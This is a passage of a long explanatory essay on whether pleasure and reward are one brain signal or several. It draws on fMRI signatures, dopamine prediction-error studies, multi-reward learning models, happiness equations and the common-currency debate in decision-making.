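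The humor test is the most relevant to fun. People looked at cartoons from the *New Yorker* and guessed which caption had won the magazine's contest. The researchers usually told them they were right, whatever they chose. In the control task, they chose descriptive captions. Both tasks involved looking, deciding and pressing buttons, but the fun of the jokes is hard to separate from the pleasure of being told they guessed correctly.

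The weaker scores for money fit the division between liking and other parts of reward, since the money tasks produced little pleasure. A different pattern, trained to distinguish monetary gains from losses, did so with a score of 0.85 but couldn't distinguish the pleasant conditions from their controls. So the human data also suggest that the brain's response to reward isn't always a response to pleasure.

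Kragel and colleagues also analyzed scans from 19 people who had taken naloxone, which blocks opioids, in one session and a placebo in another. With naloxone, people got less pleasure from erotic images and their brain activity matched the signature less closely, both by about half a standard deviation. The drops for money were smaller and not statistically significant. This is the best evidence that the signature is related to the opioid system in the rat experiments, though the group was small and the effects for erotic images were only just significant.

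### What a pattern classifier can prove

Kragel and colleagues' signature is a pattern classifier, a rule that uses brain activity to identify which of several conditions a person was in. A classifier can succeed even if the brain has no shared pleasure process. Suppose one area responds only to pleasant tastes and another only to jokes. A classifier that adds the activity in both areas will detect both pleasures, though the brain itself may never combine the two signals.

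The four tests partly address this worry. The training studies included neither drinks nor jokes, so a classifier that had only learned a separate area for each training pleasure would not be expected to work on them. Drinks and jokes must therefore each have something in common with the training pleasures, but not necessarily the same thing. The drinks might share something with pictures of food, and the jokes something else with videos of loved ones.

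Another result points the same way. When Kragel and colleagues restricted the classifier to areas where hotspots are known or suspected, it did almost as well on drinks but fell to about chance on humor. When they left those areas out, it did nearly as well on drinks and slightly better on humor. If one hotspot network generated all pleasure and the classifier were detecting its output, leaving out the network should have made the classifier perform worse.

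The signature also doesn't measure how much pleasure someone feels. Its training labels recorded only whether each study belonged to the pleasant group, not how pleasant people found it. The most pleasant drink got an average reading of 0.033, while the control task of choosing descriptive captions for cartoons, without any jokes, got 0.118. If the readings were amounts of pleasure, the control task would be more than three times as pleasant as the best drink. The scanners and tasks differed between the studies, so the readings may not be comparable, but a single quantity of pleasure would have to be comparable across activities.

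Kragel and colleagues caution that the classifier's success doesn't necessarily mean pleasure is undifferentiated, and that they designed it to find what pleasures have in common. A stronger test would be to have the same people rate jokes and drinks in one scanner, and check whether equally pleasant ones gave equal readings. Even equal readings would only show that the measured brain activity tracked pleasure. To show that it produced pleasure, researchers would have to change that activity and see whether people's enjoyment changed.

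### Codes for one sense and codes for several

In *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, Chikazoe, Lee and colleagues (2014) asked whether pleasant sights and pleasant tastes produce the same pattern of activity in a given brain area. They showed 16 people 128 pictures, then gave the same people sweet, sour, salty, bitter and tasteless liquids. Participants gave each picture and taste one rating for how positive it was and another for how negative it was.

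About three quarters of the orbitofrontal areas that responded to valence became more active for both good and bad pictures, so the overall level of activity did little to distinguish the two. The researchers therefore compared fine-grained patterns of activity. If an area encodes valence, two equally pleasant pictures should produce similar patterns there, and a pleasant and an unpleasant picture should produce different ones. If the senses share that code, a pleasant picture should also produce a pattern like that of a pleasant taste.

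The orbitofrontal cortex had a shared code for the valence of pictures and tastes (how pleasant or unpleasant they were), while other areas had codes specific to one sense. In the ventral temporal cortex, which helps people recognize objects, activity patterns tracked the valence of both pictures and tastes, but the two sets of patterns had nothing detectable in common. Overlapping activity is therefore weak evidence for a shared process, because an ordinary scan might show both senses activating an area without revealing that the area handles them differently.

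The shared code also carried over from one person to another, but only weakly. When the researchers predicted the valence of one person's experience from other people's brain patterns, they were right 55.6 percent of the time for pictures, and about 54 percent when predicting tastes from pictures or pictures from tastes. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. By comparison, they could identify which picture a person was looking at with 80 percent accuracy from patterns in the ventral temporal cortex. The shared code may be much clearer in the brain than in the scan, because fMRI averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at each point.

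*Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* describes a similar mixture for the values people learn to attach to sounds and images. Activity in one frontal area tracked the value of both, while separate parts of the orbitofrontal cortex tracked the value of sounds and of images. The fun of puzzles and roller coasters is unlikely to be much simpler.

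### People who don't enjoy music

Some healthy people get no pleasure from music, a condition called specific musical anhedonia. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero, Zatorre and colleagues, 2014) describes a group who heard music normally and weren't depressed. Music that others enjoy gave them little pleasure and caused none of the usual involuntary bodily responses, but they responded normally to winning money. About 10 percent of people have very low sensitivity to music, according to UBneuro's *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, which describes a 2026 review from the same research team.

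Brain scans suggest that a shared reward process could still leave someone able to enjoy other things but not music, so this condition is weaker evidence for separate pleasures than it first appears. *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* compared three groups of 15 people who differed in how much they enjoyed music. In those who didn't enjoy it, the accumbens responded weakly to music but normally to gambling. Its connection with the right auditory cortex, which processes sound, was also weaker in this group and stronger in people who especially loved music. UBneuro's researchers conclude that the reward circuit works but that signals from music don't reach it well.

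On that account, musical anhedonia is compatible with a single signal, because music could stop contributing to the signal while other sources of pleasure still did. *The pleasurable urge to move to music* goes too far in inferring from the condition that people have a distinct pleasure response for each source. Its main finding, which is more informative, is that people with musical anhedonia felt as much of a pleasurable urge to move to music as anyone else. Music may therefore give pleasure by more than one route, with only one of them blocked, and a person who finds a song dull to listen to could still have fun dancing to it.

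Money is also a poor comparison for studying pleasure. Kragel and colleagues found that money tasks mostly reveal something other than pleasure, so a normal response to gambling in people with musical anhedonia could mean only that their wanting and learning are intact, without testing liking. They do say they enjoy food and sex. Scanning them while they enjoy a meal or a joke would better test whether the same circuit produces those pleasures.

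### Carruthers's case for one natural kind

The philosopher Peter Carruthers used evidence of this sort to argue, in *Valence and Value* (2018), that valence is a single natural kind. Emotion Researcher's *Valence* summarizes his reasons, which amount to this argument:

1. A single brain network underlies valence. It responds to things as different as sex and money, whether people see, touch or imagine them.
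2. The same treatment can change the valence of very different experiences. Paracetamol, for example, affects both physical pain and the pain of social rejection.
3. If different experiences are pleasant in the same way, people can use their pleasantness to choose between, say, a good meal and a good book.
4. The best explanation of all this is that valence is one natural kind.

The first premise depends heavily on overlapping activity, but Chikazoe and colleagues showed that one brain area can handle two senses in different ways. The orbitofrontal code they found to be shared between senses supports Carruthers better, but it covers only pictures and tastes. The second premise is weaker than it looks because one drug can change two separate processes, as alcohol does with speech and balance. The third premise describes an advantage of having a common kind of pleasantness, which isn't evidence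 that one exists. People might also compare options in some other way.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) thinks valence represents, roughly and without concepts, how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. He compares it to the sense of number that lets people see which of two crowds is larger without counting. Valence guides choices, drives learning when things turn out better or worse than expected, and draws attention to what matters. It can do some of this unconsciously, so his claim is more about a single signal than a single feeling.

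He also argues that positive and negative valence are separate quantities, not two halves of one scale with zero in the middle. In his reading of the neuroscience, positive valence depends mostly on the ventral striatum, which includes the accumbens, and on parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Negative valence depends mostly on the amygdala, the anterior insula and other parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. He adds that people can still compare the two directly and trade one off against the other.

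Separate amounts of excitement and dread describe a roller coaster ride better than a single scale does. Suppose a woman near the top of the climb has 6 units of each, while a man in a waiting room has none of either. A scale that subtracts dread from excitement gives both of them 0, even though their experiences are clearly different. Recording the two amounts separately gives (6, 6) for her and (0, 0) for him.

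The brain evidence for separating pleasure from displeasure is mixed. Chikazoe and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex represents pleasant and unpleasant experiences as opposite ends of one continuum. In the rat accumbens, some sites produce both eating and fear within the same hour. Carruthers also needs to explain how the brain compares pleasure and displeasure if they are separate quantities. If it converts them to a common scale, it does use a single value, though perhaps only when making a choice.

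### Is it pleasantness or value?

Several works from 2026 deny that valence is unified. Walicki's undergraduate research project, *Pleasantness of a Different Kind* (2026), draws on work about complex emotions to argue that there are different kinds of valence. *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?* (2026) goes further, arguing that sorting basic emotional experiences into positive and negative hampers research, and that psychologists can better explain fear or anger by asking how a person judges the situation and what she is inclined to do. On this view, valence belongs to how people feel about their feelings, which depends partly on whether they felt the way they wanted to.

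That view describes the roller coaster well, because the woman is afraid, wanted to be afraid, and is glad about it. It works less well for simple pleasures. A newborn licking sugar from its lips is surely not comparing how it feels with how it wanted to feel. Defenders could answer that the baby's face shows a liking reaction and not necessarily a feeling, but adults also enjoy sweet things without judging their own enjoyment.

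The most direct reply to Carruthers is *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?* (2026), a conference paper. It argues that researchers have confused felt valence with value. In its account, felt valence depends on the sense involved, while value is an abstract quantity that the brain uses to compare options. On this view, the shared code in the orbitofrontal cortex represents value, which Carruthers has mistaken for pleasantness.

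Part of the paper's evidence is that pleasantness already affects processing in the individual senses. For example, nerve cells in the lining of the nose cluster in patches that respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant smells. Most of the brain's responses to the valence of tastes also differ from its responses to the valence of pictures. The argument that the shared part is value rests largely on finding the two in the same brain areas. This inference has the same weakness as the one behind Carruthers's first premise, because if two kinds of pleasantness can occupy one area, pleasantness and value can too.

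Kragel and colleagues' results also count somewhat against the paper. If pleasures had only abstract value in common, a signature trained on many pleasures should have distinguished winning $5 from winning $1 at least as well as it distinguished a nice drink from a neutral one, but it did worse with the money. The groups were small, so the gap could be partly due to chance. A shared pattern for pleasure might also exist alongside a shared code for value.

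Chikazoe and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the shared code follows pleasantness or value, because participants only rated pictures and tastes, and people would usually choose the pictures they find pleasant. Researchers would need to test cases where someone chooses the less pleasant option, such as a woman who would enjoy a roller coaster more but chooses an evening of jokes because she promised her friends. The shared code would be following pleasantness if it were stronger for the roller coaster, and value if it were stronger for the evening with her friends. In the second case, her brain could rank different kinds of fun on one scale without their being pleasant in the same way.

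## Reward learning in the brain: one teaching signal or several

A brain scan averages over so many neurons that it can hide whether the brain computes one reward quantity or several. Recordings from single neurons give more detail, and the early ones from dopamine neurons pointed to one quantity. Those early recordings are still the best biological support for the idea that a puzzle, a joke and a roller coaster all contribute to the same reward signal.

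### The classic finding

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys that got a drop of juice shortly after a signal such as a light. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. Once a monkey had learned what the light meant, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired below their normal rate at about the time it was due. In 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that a reward prediction error would likewise be positive when juice came unexpectedly, zero when it came as expected, and negative when it failed to come.

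The signal also seemed general. According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, dopamine neurons respond to a reward cue whether the animal sees, hears or feels it. They also respond equally to a likely small reward and an unlikely large one, if the two are worth the same on average.

Dopamine neurons have unusually large axons, the fibers that carry their output, and dopamine spreads beyond the junctions between neurons. Many researchers therefore thought that the whole striatum, a deep brain region that includes the accumbens, receives the same prediction error and learns from it. In that case, fun could have many sources but only one signal. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) supports part of this view. When researchers stimulated striatal neurons that connect back to the dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons responded to changes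 in the stimulation much as the prediction-error formula requires, including a discount factor below 1.

*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (2026) describes the resemblance between dopamine and prediction errors as probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but notes that even in the original proposal only a fraction of the neurons fitted the pattern. Mahajan and Seymour (2025) point out in *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning* that most experiments use a single kind of reward, such as juice. Those experiments can't show whether a monkey's neurons would respond differently to another reward, such as a banana.

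### What happens when hunger changes

A learner that stores one value for each option also has trouble when its needs change. In one experiment, rats learned that one lever went with a pleasant sugar solution and another with a horribly salty one. The researchers then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. The rats approached the salt lever immediately, before tasting salt in their new condition. A standard temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding that lever, because all its experience with it was bad.

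Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain the rats' behavior with a small change to the standard theory. They split reward into kinds, such as food, water and salt, and multiply each kind by a weight for how much the animal currently needs it:

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

If r₁ is food, then m₁ is something like hunger. A weight can also be negative, as it would be for salt when the body already has too much. The learner keeps a separate value for each kind of reward and corrects it with a separate prediction error:

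δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

The weights don't appear in this formula, so the animal can learn where the food is without being hungry. They come in when it works out what a situation is worth to it now:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Suppose a mouse knows that a left tunnel leads to 10 units of food and a right tunnel to 6 units of water.

| | Left tunnel | Right tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for food | 10 | 0 |
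| Stored value for water | 0 | 6 |
| Total when hungry and thirsty (weights 1 and 1) | 10 | 6 |
| Total after a meal (weights 0.2 and 1) | 2 | 6 |

The mouse switches to the right tunnel on its next trip, without having learned anything new. A mouse that had stored only the totals, 10 and 6, would go left again. The food would now be worth only 2, giving a prediction error of −8. With a learning rate of one tenth, the mouse would lower the left tunnel's value from 10 to 9.2. If it stayed equally full, it would need seven trips before that value fell below 6. When it got hungry again, its stored values would favor the water, so it would keep going right until it happened to try the left tunnel.

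If the weights never changed, the two mice would make the same choices, because averaging the weighted sum of rewards gives the same result as averaging each kind of reward and then taking the weighted sum. So if an experiment keeps an animal's hunger and thirst constant, researchers can't tell from the animal's choices whether it stores one value or several.

The model could also explain why someone gets sick of puzzles but not of her friends' jokes, since hours of puzzles might lower only the weight on challenge. But Millidge and colleagues designed it for bodily needs. They think the brain's types of reward may include social ones, and that the brain may learn new types, but they have no evidence that challenge is one of them. Their model also still combines the separate values into one total.

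The rats' response to salt could have explanations other than separate values. A rat that could plan might remember that the lever brings salt and work out that salt is now good. Or it might store how often each situation leads to every other one, a method called the successor representation, and combine this with its current needs. Millidge and colleagues reply that their method needs much less memory than the successor representation. In a simulated room of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stored 108 numbers instead of 1,296. They add that even fruit flies, which have no cortex to plan with, adjust their behavior to their needs.

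Measurements of dopamine fit the model too. In one experiment, researchers let rats eat or drink their fill of one reward and then presented the levers. The lever for that reward caused a smaller release of dopamine on the first trial, before the rats had received any more of it. To match these data, Millidge and colleagues had to multiply the prediction errors by the weights as well, which makes a full animal learn about food more slowly. The experiment shows that dopamine reflects current needs immediately, though a planning system could have the same effect if its output reached the dopamine neurons.

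### One monkey and nineteen neurons

The more direct prediction is that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another. Millidge and colleagues knew of only one published experiment that could test this for cues predicting different kinds of reward, and the relevant part included only 19 neurons from one monkey. The monkey saw one of five images, three standing for different amounts of juice and two for different amounts of banana. Its earlier choices had shown that it liked the largest amounts of juice and banana best.

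The neurons' responses to the images for these two favorites were almost uncorrelated. If every dopamine neuron carried the same error, both images should have caused a burst in all of them, and a neuron that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other. Two neurons fired noticeably less than usual after the image for the large helping of banana, although it was the monkey's second favorite reward. In seven of the 19, the response to value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Chance would produce about one such neuron at the threshold the researchers used, and when they shuffled the labels 1,000 times they never got seven.

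Most of the neurons carried a mixture of the two errors. Millidge and colleagues simulated a network with such mixtures and found that it could still learn separate values for juice and banana. But all 19 neurons also fired more for rewards the monkey valued more, so a common value signal with variations for each kind of reward fits the data about as well as several distinct signals do. A pattern found in one monkey may also not hold in others. The evidence is stronger in fruit flies, which have separate dopamine neurons for sugar, water and courtship, and another study found mammalian dopamine neurons that respond preferentially to food or water.

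### Neurons that differ about the same reward

Dopamine neurons can signal different errors even if there is only one kind of reward. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10. One neuron's signal might be based on a prediction of 8 and another's on a prediction of 2. If the reward is 5, the first signals an error of −3 and the second an error of +3. Somebody recording the two neurons might conclude that they respond to different things, when they are only comparing the same reward with different predictions. Together, their signals carry information about the range of possible rewards, which would be lost in an average.

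Neurons can also differ in how steeply they discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step is worth 8.1 now, more than a reward of 4 on the first step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth only 2.5, less than the earlier one. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (2025) found such differences between dopamine neurons in mice. Neurons that discounted less steeply in one task tended to do so in another, so how steeply a neuron discounts seems to be a lasting property of the cell.

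*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), a study led by Margarida Sousa, combined the two ideas. Mice smelled odors that predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays. The researchers could use less than half a second of the neurons' activity after an odor to reconstruct a map of how large the reward might be and when it might come. The supplement lists 43 identified dopamine neurons from six mice, more than came from the monkey but still a small sample.

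An animal could use such a map to adapt to its needs. In Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones*, Sousa suggests that a hungry mouse would give more weight to small, quick rewards, while a full one could wait for something better. But if food and water come in equally valuable amounts after the same delay, their maps are identical, and no reweighting by size or time could make a thirsty mouse choose the water. These findings add detail to the single-reward theory without replacing it, because a brain with such a map could still treat the fun of a puzzle and the fun of a roller coaster as amounts of the same thing.

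### Errors that are not about reward

Some dopamine signals don't seem to track reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go to a port on the left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine rose when a mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to the reward.

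Greenstreet and colleagues think this signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal does and what it was likely to do in that situation. The signal shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement became less predictable and the signal grew again. Making a reward larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal.

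This signal can still drive learning. When the researchers triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made a particular choice, the mice gradually became more likely to make that choice. Yet the mice neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the same stimulation, so it apparently didn't feel good or bad to them. In the researchers' simulations, a learner with only action errors never mastered the task, because it repeated its random early choices. Adding action errors to reward errors made learning faster and stored the result as a habit. A habit like this might be another reason the man with his phone at two in the morning starts the next round.

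Dopamine can also signal errors in predicting events that have no value. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue predicts another. In regions including the accumbens, dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions as well as later errors in predicting reward. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) found that dopamine in mice increased with the size of a water reward in all four regions studied, but less consistently in some, including the medial prefrontal cortex.

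These findings rule out the simple picture in which all dopamine neurons send the same signal, but they don't show that there are several kinds of reward. A brain could have a single reward variable and use other dopamine signals to form habits and learn about neutral events. Only neurons that prefer one kind of reward are direct evidence against a single reward variable, and for cues that predict different rewards, the evidence from mammals still comes mostly from the one monkey.

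### Putting separate values back together

If the brain learns several values, it still has to combine them to act, which is harder than it seemed in the example of the mouse in the tunnels. Suppose the woman can go to the fair, where she has time for either the roller coaster, worth 8 units of thrill, or a picnic with her friends, worth 8 units of company. She can instead take her friends to a trampoline park, which offers 5 units of each. If thrill and company count equally, the park is better, with 10 units against 8.

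Now suppose she has learned the two values separately, each on the assumption that she will do whatever is best for that value alone. The fair gets 8 for thrill and 8 for company, a total of 16, so she goes to the fair. The sum is wrong because it assumes she will both ride the coaster and go to the picnic. Mahajan and Seymour show the same error in a task with two juices. The best plan is worth 3.5 after going left and 4.5 after going right, but adding the separate values gives 5 for each, so the learner chooses at random.

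The Reward Bases model avoids this mistake because it values each situation by what the animal actually goes on to do. But Mahajan and Seymour argue that this causes another problem. If the woman spends months going to the fair for company and never rides the coaster, she will learn that the fair offers no thrills, and that value will be wrong when she next wants a thrill. In their simulations, learners of this type kept unlearning the value of one juice while they pursued the other.

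Their own proposal changes what the learner tries to maximize. At each step it gets its reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of acting, which can be random behavior or its own past habits:

reward − τ × (departure from the default)

The number τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty. Mahajan and Seymour prove that a learner of this kind can learn values separately and still find the best possible plan, provided it combines the rewards with a "softmax" formula instead of adding them. With a small τ, this formula comes close to counting only the largest good. The woman would then go to the fair after all, because 8 units of one good would beat 5 units of each. That plan is the best one for the goal the formula defines, which might not be her goal. The researchers also simulated a version that adds the rewards, and it too did better than the faulty method.

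Mahajan and Seymour also use the penalty to explain the tail of the striatum differently. When the default is the learner's own habits, the penalty is large early in learning and shrinks as those habits come to match the learner's choices, much like the signal that Greenstreet and colleagues measured. The system that Greenstreet and colleagues regard as separate and value-free would then be one term in a single quantity that the brain maximizes. Mahajan and Seymour explain the tail's responses to threats within the same framework. So far their account rests on simulations that reproduce the general shape of the data, but a model with a separate habit system reproduces it too.

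### Does enjoyment follow the signal?

A teaching signal might have nothing to do with how fun feels. Rats with almost no dopamine still show normal liking reactions to sugar, which is a reason to doubt that dopamine errors produce pleasure. But the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and his colleagues found that people's happiness from moment to moment does follow prediction errors. Participants in their task repeatedly chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble, and every few choices they rated how happy they were. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (2024) gives the equation that describes the ratings:

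happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

The sums run over all trials j up to the current one, t. CR is a sure amount the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble she chose, and RPE is how much the gamble then paid above or below that average. The weight w₀ is her baseline mood, and the other weights measure how strongly each kind of event affects her mood. Here γ is a forgetting factor that makes older events count for less, not the discount factor applied to future rewards.

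The equation makes it possible to ask whether happiness follows the reward or the error. For a single gamble, the last two terms add up to

w₂EV + w₃(payoff − EV) = w₃ × payoff + (w₂ − w₃) × EV

If w₂ and w₃ are equal, the expectation cancels out and only the payoff matters. If w₃ is larger, the same payoff brings more happiness to someone who expected less. For example, if w₂ = 1 and w₃ = 2, someone who gets $10 from an even chance of $0 or $10 has an EV of 5 and an error of +5, so the terms add up to 15. Someone who gets the same $10 from an even chance of $10 or $20 has an EV of 15 and an error of −5, so the terms add up to 5.

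*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarizes the evidence connecting these ratings to dopamine. Activity in the ventral striatum predicted happiness, and a drug that raises dopamine made prediction errors affect happiness more. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings in rats, because a happiness rating may reflect how well things are going, while a liking reaction is a response to a taste. A person can thoroughly enjoy a coffee that is exactly as good as she expected without becoming happier.

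Other people's rewards also affect happiness. *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues, 2016) found that unequal outcomes lowered people's happiness on average, even when the inequality was in their favor. Extra terms in the equation can account for this, but it will always produce one number, because the researchers ask only one question.

Chew, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Intrinsic Reward*, came closer to studying fun by adding a small game of skill. On each trial, 33 people in a scanner chose between two boxes, one worth about 50 points and the other about 25, then steered a cursor past four barriers to reach the box. The points were converted to money. Hitting a barrier didn't reduce the payment, and all the participants later said they had understood this. The researchers adjusted the cursor's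 speed so that everyone avoided all the barriers on about 70 percent of trials.

Average happiness was 63.8 after a choice of the better box and 59.5 after the worse one. It was 63.5 after a clean run and 60.0 after a collision, so playing well for its own sake mattered almost as much as the difference between the boxes. The researchers described the ratings with two sums:

happiness(t) = w_reward Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ Rewardⱼ + w_performance Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ Performanceⱼ

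After the ratings, points and run results were standardized, the average weights were 0.39 for reward and 0.18 for performance. The forgetting factor, γ, averaged 0.48, so an event counted for about half as much one trial later and a quarter as much after two. The equation explained 26 percent of the variation in happiness, compared with 19 percent for points alone and 9 percent for performance alone. Giving points and performance separate forgetting factors hardly improved the fit, as one would expect if both contributed to a single mood.

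People whose happiness depended more on the points were not especially sensitive to playing well. This does not establish that the two enjoyments are separate, because the researchers had rescaled each person's ratings to have the same spread. Rescaling made people who reacted strongly to everything look the same as people who reacted weakly to everything, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a general capacity for enjoyment.

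In the scans, points and clean runs raised activity in overlapping parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead. Overlap doesn't establish a shared code, as the work on pictures and tastes showed. But people whose happiness depended relatively more on playing well also had a relatively stronger response to playing well in this area. This match between ratings and brain activity suggests that the weights measure something real about each person.

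The clean runs are also hard to explain if fun is learning progress. The cursor's speed didn't change significantly between the two halves of the experiment, so the participants seem to have stopped improving, yet playing well still made them happier. This is consistent with a theory based on prediction error, because at a success rate of 70 percent, every clean run goes slightly better than expected. But the experiment can't show that people enjoyed the prediction error itself, because subtracting the same expectation from every run leaves the differences between runs unchanged.

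Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of an option's reward was unrelated to its chance of winning. This let them separate the errors people learn from and the size of the reward. If someone thinks an option wins 70 percent of the time and it does win, her error about the probability is 0.3, whether she gets 10 points or 80. Happiness followed this error and not the reward prediction error, which depends on the size of the reward. Points did affect happiness in the study by Chew and colleagues, but in that study they also indicated which box was currently better. People's choices in Blain and Rutledge's task did depend on reward size, so a participant might pick an option because it could yield 80 points, yet be no happier to win 80 than 10.

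## Whether choosing between pleasures requires a common currency

People often choose between pleasures that have little in common, and many theorists think they could do so only with a shared scale. Suppose the woman has one free evening and can spend it at a concert or at a dinner with friends. She would skip an average concert for an excellent dinner, and an average dinner for an excellent concert. Researchers call the scale she supposedly uses a common currency, because it would let her compare music with company as money lets a shopper compare bread with soap. The argument that this currency is pleasure has three steps:

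1. People trade unlike pleasures, such as a concert and a dinner, against each other.
2. They could do this only if they measured both on a common scale.
3. That scale is pleasure.

The second step is also popular outside philosophy. Spurrett (2009), in *Need there be a common currency for decision-making?*, finds versions of it among economists, animal behavior researchers and neuroscientists, some of whom think options must share a scale to count as competing.

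### Cabanac's trades

The first step requires people to trade one pleasure against another. Choosing between them isn't enough, since a person can choose by tossing a coin. In a trade, enough of one good makes up for a loss of another, so a better band might make up for missing a friend's stories.

In the 1980s, the physiologist Michel Cabanac ran experiments in which people seemed to trade one sensation against another, and his work made pleasure a leading candidate for the common currency. He and Jacques LeBlanc had volunteers walk on a treadmill in a climate-controlled room. In some sessions the researchers set the slope and the walkers chose the temperature, and in others it was the other way around. The walkers rated how pleasant or unpleasant their sensations were, and tended to choose combinations with a high total rating. In another experiment, Cabanac paid people to hold a painful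 posture, and they held it longer when he paid more. He summed up his view in the title of a 1992 article, *Pleasure: the common currency*.

The treadmill experiment isn't a clean test of trading, because climbing heats the body, which changes how pleasant a cool room feels. The posture experiment is better evidence of trading, since money and aching legs are largely unrelated. But it is weaker evidence about pleasure, because people can want money without enjoying it.

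Later experiments studied opinions rather than bodily comfort. In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) had people read about political and social problems and rate how pleasant or unpleasant each possible decision was. The participants then picked decisions from a multiple-choice list, mostly the ones they had rated as pleasant. Those who picked the most rational decisions also picked pleasant ones, though these were less pleasant than the ones people chose spontaneously. This fits the third step, but the ratings may measure approval rather than pleasure. Someone who supports a policy probably likes reading about it, and would then choose it because she supports it. Shuffling the questions also changed which decisions people picked, which would be surprising if each decision had a fixed amount of pleasure.

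### A value signal in the brain

If people compare options on one scale, the brain should contain something that represents that scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a 2015 commentary, describes the excitement when neuroscientists began to find brain activity that rose and fell with value, meaning how much an option is worth to a particular person. Researchers estimate this value from the person's choices.

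Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed the imaging evidence in *The root of all value* (2012) and concluded that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which also responded to points and clean runs in the cursor game, tracks the value of many kinds of reward on a common scale. Besides overlapping activity, some of the studies found that activity in this area tracked the rate at which people exchanged one good for another, such as money for food or for a look at an attractive face.

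Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard. A classifier trained on brain activity from the visual trials could also decode the value of lotteries that people heard. This is good evidence that some brain activity tracks value regardless of the sense involved. But every option was a gamble or a safe alternative to one, so the experiment can't show whether the same activity would reflect the relative value of a concert and a dinner.

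### Choosing without measuring

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can calculate a common value when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. They define value as a number that an item has regardless of what else is on offer. Someone can choose between an orange and a car without such numbers, taking the orange if she is very thirsty or the car if she has to get across town.

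Simple rules can settle closer cases. One such rule is the priority heuristic. The woman would first compare the concert and the dinner on whatever matters most to her, such as which friends are going, and stop there if one was clearly better. Otherwise she would compare them on the next consideration, perhaps the price, without ever adding friends and price together.

Hayden and Niv use the example of bees choosing a nest site to show how a good choice can emerge without anyone calculating each option's overall value. Sites differ in roughly 20 ways that matter to a swarm, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and not very accurately. Scouts that like a site race to recruit others to support it. The strength of a scout's signal correlates weakly with the site's quality, so an observer might mistake it for a measure of total value.

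A chooser can also learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. In one common kind of reinforcement learner, a part called the critic estimates how good the whole situation is, and another called the actor learns a tendency to take each action. The actor may end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then acts as well as possible, but these numbers don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

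Some human choices look like those of such a learner. In an experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two other options lost less often. They then chose between the worse option from the winning pair and the better option from the losing pair. The first sometimes won and the second sometimes lost, so anyone comparing the options' values should have chosen the first. People tended to choose the second, which had been the better choice in its own pair. This is strong evidence against a stored value that ignores context, but people might still have stored values by scoring each result against the average for its pair.

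*Evidence against the common currency hypothesis in human decision-making* reports a related experiment in which people chose between options they had learned about by trying them and lotteries whose terms they could read. Such choices should be easy if people put both kinds of knowledge on one scale, but they gave too little weight to what they had learned from experience.

Hayden and Niv also question whether "value neurons" represent value. In an early experiment, neurons in a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Their activity looks more like the result of a comparison than an input to one. Other neurons in the area fire less for better options, and most show no relation to value. Attention, surprise and preparation for movement also tend to increase with value, so any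 of them could produce activity that looks like a value signal.

Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent amounts of value, then two offers of 0.05 milliliters of juice together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.10, even when the animal has never seen that pair before. They knew of no experiment that had tried this. The test is a good one, but it would be fairer to compare a pair and a single offer that the animal treats as equal, because a second helping may be worth less than the first.

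### A scale for each goal

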